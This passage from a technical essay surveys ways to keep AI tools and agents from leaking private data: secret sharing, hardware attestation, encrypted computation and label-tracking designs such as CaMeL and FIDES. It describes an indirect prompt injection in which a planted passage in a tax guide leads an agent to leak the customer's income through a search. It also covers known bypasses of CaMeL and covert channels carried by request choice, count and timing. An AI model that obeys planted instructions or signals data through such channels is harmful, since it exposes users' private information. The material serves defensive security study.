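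The client can also add up the income and subtract the deductions itself, so that the vendor learns one number instead of the whole file. To hide even that number, the client could ask for the tax on every whole thousand dollars from zero to $1,023,000 and keep the one answer it needs. Every customer would send the same list, so the request would reveal nothing about anyone's income. But this takes 1,024 calculations, and a firm like WebTax would reveal its whole tax table to each customer. If the tax depended on three such numbers, the list would need more than a billion entries.

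Two companies that don't collude can share the work with less computation. Suppose one employer paid the customer $61,000. The client picks a random number below a million, say 734,512, and sends it to the first company. It sends 326,488 to the second, because the two numbers add up to 1,061,000, which becomes 61,000 when the client drops the million. Each company sees only a random number. If the client splits the income from another employer in the same way, each company can add its two numbers, and the client can combine the two sums to get the total.

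Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because the companies have to exchange messages. The general method, multi-party computation, keeps the data secret unless all the companies, or a large share of them, collude. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a security review of a Google system, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) considered this method infeasible for running modern AI models.

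A size cap is a cruder way to send less. WhatsApp's Private Processing system runs AI models on users' messages inside protected hardware, but a model can send out web searches in plain text. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), each search is limited to 100 characters and each prompt to five searches. Meta also separates the searches from the user's identity and lets the user see them. The cap prevents a model from sending out a long conversation, but it does little to protect short secrets. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, the 500 characters allowed per prompt can carry 3,000 bits, enough for three of the 1,000-bit tax records from the earlier example.

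### Checking what a remote machine runs

Remote attestation lets a customer find out which program a remote machine is running before sending it any data. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The processor takes a measurement of the software, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the software does, and signs it with a key built into the hardware.

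Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses attestation for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. A server, called a node, starts up. It runs only code that Apple has signed, and its security chip holds the private key for decrypting requests.
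3. The user's device gets a list of available nodes. It checks their certificates, and compares their signed measurements with the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only nodes that passed the check can decrypt it.
5. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Apple calls this design stateless, and it has the same aim as Lampson's memoryless rule. The hardware enforces only part of it. A node encrypts its disk with a random key that it replaces at every restart, so earlier files become unreadable. But between requests on a running node, the user depends on Apple's software to delete the data. Apple periodically recycles the memory in case the software misses something.

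The nodes have no remote login for administrators and no general logging. They can send out only logs and metrics in fixed formats that Apple has audited. These outputs are holes in the KeyKOS sense, but Apple restricts what goes through them, whereas a KeyKOS factory only listed its holes.

A KeyKOS factory reported where a program could send data without examining the program's code. Attestation only identifies the code, so somebody has to examine it to determine where it could send data. Apple publishes the software images for this purpose, along with some of the source code. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, points out that outsiders can inspect these images but cannot rebuild them from source.

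Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish an image, so a device may trust a release that no outsider has examined yet. The log still makes it riskier for Apple to leak data secretly, because researchers can later check what the nodes were running.

A tax vendor with secret code could not publish it for inspection. In principle, attestation could instead cover a published sandbox that runs the vendor's secret program and connects only to the customer. The customer would check the sandbox's measurement without needing to see the program. This could give a mutually suspicious customer and vendor what Miller said they need, a machine that both are willing to rely on. Private Cloud Compute doesn't offer this to outside vendors, since Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

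### Who vouches for the hardware

*OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware that attests to it. This is true of the original system, but in June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that components that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a preview that summer.

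WhatsApp's Private Processing also separates the two roles. Meta runs the service, AMD and NVIDIA make the protected hardware, and Cloudflare keeps the log. Before sending messages, the user's phone sends a fresh random number and checks that the signed report includes it. This stops an attacker from replaying an old report from a machine that has since changed. Meta gives eligible researchers access to the programs but keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private.

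The measurement has to cover everything that can affect the program. The security company Trail of Bits audited the WhatsApp system before its launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the measurement left out some settings, so a malicious insider could have used them to run other code and still pass the check. Such a setting resembles a hole missing from the factory's list. Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. The other eight were minor.

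Even with a complete measurement, the customer must still trust the hardware's makers. Anderson and colleagues write that whoever designs and builds the chips can always add a hidden way to extract data. Google designs the AI chips in the system they reviewed, so they concluded that Google as a whole could obtain users' data, although a single rogue administrator should not be able to. Google said in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that it was publishing fingerprints of its server programs and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. Meta does not try to prevent attacks that involve collusion with its hardware suppliers.

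Recent attacks show that the hardware can also fail when its makers are honest. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that the operator of a machine with Intel's protection can infer users' prompts to a language model without decrypting its memory. The information leaks through caches and other shared hardware, which Intel's threat model excludes. Other researchers defeated the memory encryption of recent server processors with physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its protection does not cover physical attacks, and Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. This exclusion is a serious gap when the vendor owns the building that houses the machine.

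### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server's hardware with the data. The customer encrypts the income records and keeps the key. The server calculates with the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer, which only the customer can read.

Suppose the tax is 20% of any income above $15,000, and the customer earns more than that. The customer sends E(x), the encrypted income. The server subtracts 15,000 and multiplies by 0.2 without decrypting anything, which gives

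E(0.2 × (x − 15,000)).

The customer decrypts this to get the tax. If the customer might earn less than $15,000, the calculation becomes harder, because the server cannot check which case applies. CKKS, a widely used scheme for approximate arithmetic, has no operation for testing whether one number is larger than another. The programmer has to approximate the test with additions and multiplications. A wider range of possible incomes or a smaller permitted error generally requires more of these operations.

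Each multiplication uses up part of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation. The server can restore this capacity with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

For an AI tool, a realistic task is to have a small language model read a private prompt. Two teams measured this in 2026 with Llama-3-8B and a prompt of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, also tested an adaptation of an earlier method called THOR. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, tried several kinds of graphics processor:

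| Method | Graphics processors | Time to read the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| THOR, adapted by Fan and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100 | 1,651.9 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight NVIDIA H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

These times don't include generating an answer. An H100 can process an unencrypted prompt of this length in a small fraction of a second. Using eight H100s instead of one shortens the wait but more than doubles the total processor time. By comparison, the *OpenPcc* prototype added less than 10% to the graphics processor's time on the same model, not counting the overhead of the protected hardware itself. A tax formula needs far less arithmetic than a language model, so encryption is much more plausible for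 the calculator than for a remote AI assistant.

### Which substitute meets Lampson's standard

Lampson wanted confinement to work on any program, however hostile. Encrypted computing comes closest, because the server never has readable data to leak. A hostile calculator can store the encrypted records or send them to the vendor, but neither the calculator nor the vendor can read them. The calculator cannot reveal incomes through the bill or the system load, because it cannot distinguish a high income from a low one.

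This depends on the encryption being secure and on the customer's own software protecting the key. Fan and colleagues also treat the prompt's length and the running time as public, and they assume that the server follows the protocol. A server that doesn't follow it could still carry out Rotenberg's attack. It could calculate, without decrypting anything, whether the customer owns a certain stock, and put a mistake in the return if so. The customer would decrypt the return and file it without knowing that the mistake was a signal.

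Attestation meets the standard only under stronger assumptions. The hardware has to work as claimed and resist attack, the measurement has to be complete, and someone has to have examined the code. If the examined code is a sandbox around an unknown program, that program could still signal to the machine's operator through a shared cache or the system load. Even so, attestation is currently the practical choice for large AI models.

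Sending less does not meet the standard, because the vendor can do anything with the part it receives. But it requires no special hardware, and a customer can combine it with either of the other methods.

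## Leaks that pass through the agent

Two tools that could not leak anything on their own can leak data when the same agent uses both. Suppose a customer runs a document tool that can read a folder of tax papers but has no network connection, and a search tool that can use the network but cannot open files. Their sandboxes keep them apart, but the agent's language model reads the document tool's output and writes the search tool's queries, so it can copy tax data into a query that goes out over the network.

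### The agent's context as shared storage

An agent's language model works from its context, the text it receives before each step, which includes the customer's request and the results of earlier tool calls. The model can copy anything the document tool puts there into a search. In the capability graph, the agent connects the two groups that the sandboxes separated, so nobody can rule out a leak without examining the agent. That is feasible for a small program like the router manager on seL4, but nobody can yet work out how a large language model will respond to every possible document.

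A leak might happen like this:

1. The customer asks the agent to prepare a tax return and look up any rule that is unclear.
2. The document tool returns the income records and the vendor's guide to deductions. One passage in the guide addresses the agent and tells it to include the customer's total income when it searches the vendor's help site.
3. The model treats the passage as part of its instructions and writes a search that contains the income.
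4. The search tool sends the search to the help site, and the vendor reads it in the site's log.

Both tools stayed within their permissions. The attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in data that an agent will read. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces such attacks to the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data in the agent's context. The document tool need not be malicious, since the planted instructions could just as well come from an email.

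The leak breaks Lampson's transitivity rule, under which a confined program may call only confined or trusted programs. Although the document tool only returned an answer to the agent, the passage in that answer caused the agent to run the search, which counts as calling the agent in Lampson's broad sense of the word. The agent is not confined, because it can reach the network through the search tool. It is also not trustworthy in his sense, because it helps a confined program leak.

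### Labels on every value

The main remedy is to attach labels to data and have them follow it through the agent. Lipner's labels applied to whole files and programs, whereas an agent needs one on each value it handles. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. A confidentiality label lists who may read a value, and an integrity label records whether the value came from a trusted source. If the agent computes z from x and y, then

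readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is untrusted if either x or y is. For example, if the customer and the tax authority may read the income records, and the customer and an accountant may read a letter, only the customer may read a summary of both.

The simplest design gives the whole context one label. But as soon as the agent reads the vendor's guide, the context becomes untrusted, and so does every later decision. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known designs, avoid this by hiding untrusted data from the planning model. Both build on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second, isolated model reads untrusted text.

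### CaMeL: a plan written in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

- A privileged model reads the customer's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see the untrusted data.
- A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return a value.
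- An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that checks the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they describe data and do not give anyone access to an object.

For the tax return, part of the plan might be:

```python
records = read_document("income.csv")
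guide = read_document("guide.pdf")
rule = quarantined_model("Which rule is unclear?", guide)
answer = web_search(rule)
```

The passage in the guide cannot add another search, because the privileged model wrote the program without access to the guide. The passage can change the value of `rule`, but the quarantined model was not given the income records, so it cannot put the income there. If the third line had passed the quarantined model both the guide and the records, the income could have ended up in `rule`. But `rule` would then carry the records' tag, and a suitable policy would deny the search because the help site is not a permitted reader.

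*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) names the first protection control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the calls its plan provides for, and only trusted information determines the plan. The second protection, against sending data to the wrong place, also requires somebody to write the right policy.

### FIDES: a planner that sees only names

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, the planning model chooses one step at a time. If a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as `#read_document_0`. If the planner passes that name to another tool, FIDES fills in the contents and their label. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, or read them directly. Reading them directly gives the context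 the more restrictive label, which limits the calls the agent can make afterwards.

FIDES checks each call against a policy and blocks it if it fails. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must be based only on trusted data. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues reuse the policies from the FIDES tests in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), and let a sending tool run if it meets either condition. This rule stops the vendor's passage from causing a leak, but a planner that has read only trusted data could still send the income to the wrong recipient by mistake.

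Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of any sequence of steps the agent might perform. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of data d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

The definition applies the same steps to both sets of data, so it does not cover what an observer could learn from which steps the agent chose. It also does not cover timing or the size of network messages. Noninterference would cover the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because once an agent had called a tool that may read private data, it could call almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

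### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, and it plants attacks in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues ran it with the model GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against any agent that enforced the label policies. The checks also stopped many ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

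| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the whole context | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A better planning model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

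*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL's published code was run on the same benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose its calls as it goes, completed 59 and stopped nearly all the attacks. Such figures depend on the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that CaMeL has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo's tools don't provide one by default.

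CaMeL also did well against newer attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of its tasks.

These benchmarks may understate the danger to an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but they warn against concluding that the model is immune. In a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to the model found successful attacks on every frontier model tested. The vendor of a hostile tool could adapt attacks in the same way.

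### Gaps in the tracking and the repairs of 2026

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which CaMeL protected each agent. The main agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and told a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. The main agent's program inserted the summary, which included an attacker's text, into this instruction. The second agent's privileged model treated the whole instruction as trusted and, besides sending the summary, emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

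The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output, and the second agent's privileged model never sees the data. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no policies on where data may go, so they show only that attackers could not change the plan.

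The labels themselves can also miss a leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found one in CaMeL that depends on code that does not run. A version for the tax example is:

```python
low = True
high = True
if income > 100000:
    low = False
if low:
    high = False
if high:
    web_search("tax help")
```

If the income is above $100,000, the program sets `low` to false and CaMeL labels it private. The program then skips the line that would change `high`, so `high` stays true and keeps its public label, and the search goes ahead. Otherwise, `high` becomes false and no search takes place. Whether the search happens therefore reveals one bit of information about the income, although every label that CaMeL checks is public. Garby and colleagues trace the trick to Fenton, who wrote about memoryless systems in the 1970s.

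A second leak is in the code that restarts a failed plan. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data, and CaMeL does not track labels across attempts. A program that retries repeatedly could reveal all of that data one bit at a time.

Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language and checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. The theorem does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with CaMeL's policies switched off. Switching those policies on halved CaMeL's score.

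Even with correct labels, untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. Suppose the plan emails the records to an accountant whenever the guide recommends a professional review. The vendor can then trigger the email by changing the guide. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests COBRA, a system that adds constraints on the branches. CaMeLoT instead checks the whole plan against a set of rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the privileged model so that the model can repair the plan.

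The assumption that matters most for confinement is that the tools are honest. Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL, FIDES and their own design all trust the tools' code and distrust only the data, whereas Lampson's customer distrusts the program itself. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes an attack on CaMeL by a dishonest tool, which received a private email in one call and returned its text in the next. Even in strict mode, CaMeL labelled the returned text public and let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the original email to the same recipient.

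This is Lampson's leak 0, memory that lasts between calls. The labels follow data through the agent but not through the tool, so the customer also needs a sandbox that erases the tool's memory after each call.

### What a permitted call can still carry

Even a call that looks harmless can leak data. Suppose the vendor's help site has 1,024 pages, one for each whole thousand dollars of income from zero to $1,023,000, and the agent fetches the page that applies to the customer. A choice among 1,024 addresses carries ten bits, enough to reveal the customer's income to within a thousand dollars. A policy that treats fetching a page as only reading would allow the call, even though the site's owner can see which page the agent requested.

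Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, list several ways for an agent's web requests to carry information:

| What the site's owner observes | Most it can carry, in bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 | Income above or below $100,000 |
| Which of k addresses the agent requests | log₂ k | 1,024 addresses: 10 bits |
| Which of k possible numbers of requests the agent makes | log₂ k | 1 to 64 requests: 6 bits |
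| The order of m requests | log₂ m! | 7 requests: about 12 bits |
| Which of b ranges the delay or size falls into | log₂ b | 16 ranges: 4 bits |

Their experiments suggest that choices are the most reliable signal. When an agent chose among four links, its request revealed what it was looking for about 94% of the time. Timing signals were right only 59% of the time. By offering a series of choices, a website could reconstruct the subject of a user's question with an average score of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four defences, including FIDES, each changed the score by less than 0.03. This fits the definition of explicit secrecy, which does not cover the agent's choice of calls.

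Limiting the number of options in each choice does not help much, because ten choices between two links carry as much information as one choice among 1,024. FIDES has a similar weakness if its policy makes an exception for short answers. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model because it carries only one bit, though they did not test this option. Ten such answers would carry as much information as the choice of a help page.

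A loop can leak data through the number of times it runs. If a plan fetches one page for every thousand dollars of income, an income of $61,000 produces 61 requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends capping such loops or combining their requests into one. It also suggests a strict mode that blocks calls with side effects inside the loop or asks the user to confirm them.

Liang and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Lampson's masking. The agent fetches a fixed number of pages, chosen without using private data, and then picks the useful one on the customer's machine. This lowered the score for reconstructing questions from 0.89 to 0.39. In the tax example, the agent could download all 1,024 pages.

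To limit leaks through the timing and size of messages, *AgenticOS* (2026) suggests sending requests in fixed time windows and padding messages to fixed lengths. It aims only to make these channels slow and easy to monitor. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that even a tight limit on leaked bits may not limit the harm, because agents that coordinate can use those few bits to leak the most damaging facts.

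### Labels that spread and approvals that pile up

Labels that follow data tend to become more restrictive as an agent works. When the agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If it summarizes a tax return, a letter from the accountant and a bank statement, the customer might be the only person allowed to read the summary. The policy then blocks every call that would send any of the summary to someone else, and the customer has to approve each call or abandon the task.

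Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these designs lose up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo, but consider the usual comparison unfair. It lets unprotected agents do anything without asking, whereas many real agents ask a person before any consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approvals, using the model o3-mini. An ordinary agent that has to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. Adding labels to the whole context raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

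Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but tells the planner the policies so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each resulting action, so an email listing ten jobs requires only one question.

The reply is convincing for customers who would otherwise approve every action themselves. Customers who let their agents run unsupervised get fewer tasks done, though the loss may shrink as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest.

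Prudentia's shortcut also applies only to integrity. Kolluri and colleagues did not let users lift a confidentiality label in advance, because whether private data may go out depends on the situation. The customer still has to approve each call that would send income data to anyone who is not a permitted reader. People who see many such requests tend to stop reading them carefully. Even a careful customer would probably approve a request for one of the vendor's 1,024 help pages, because the address looks like any other.
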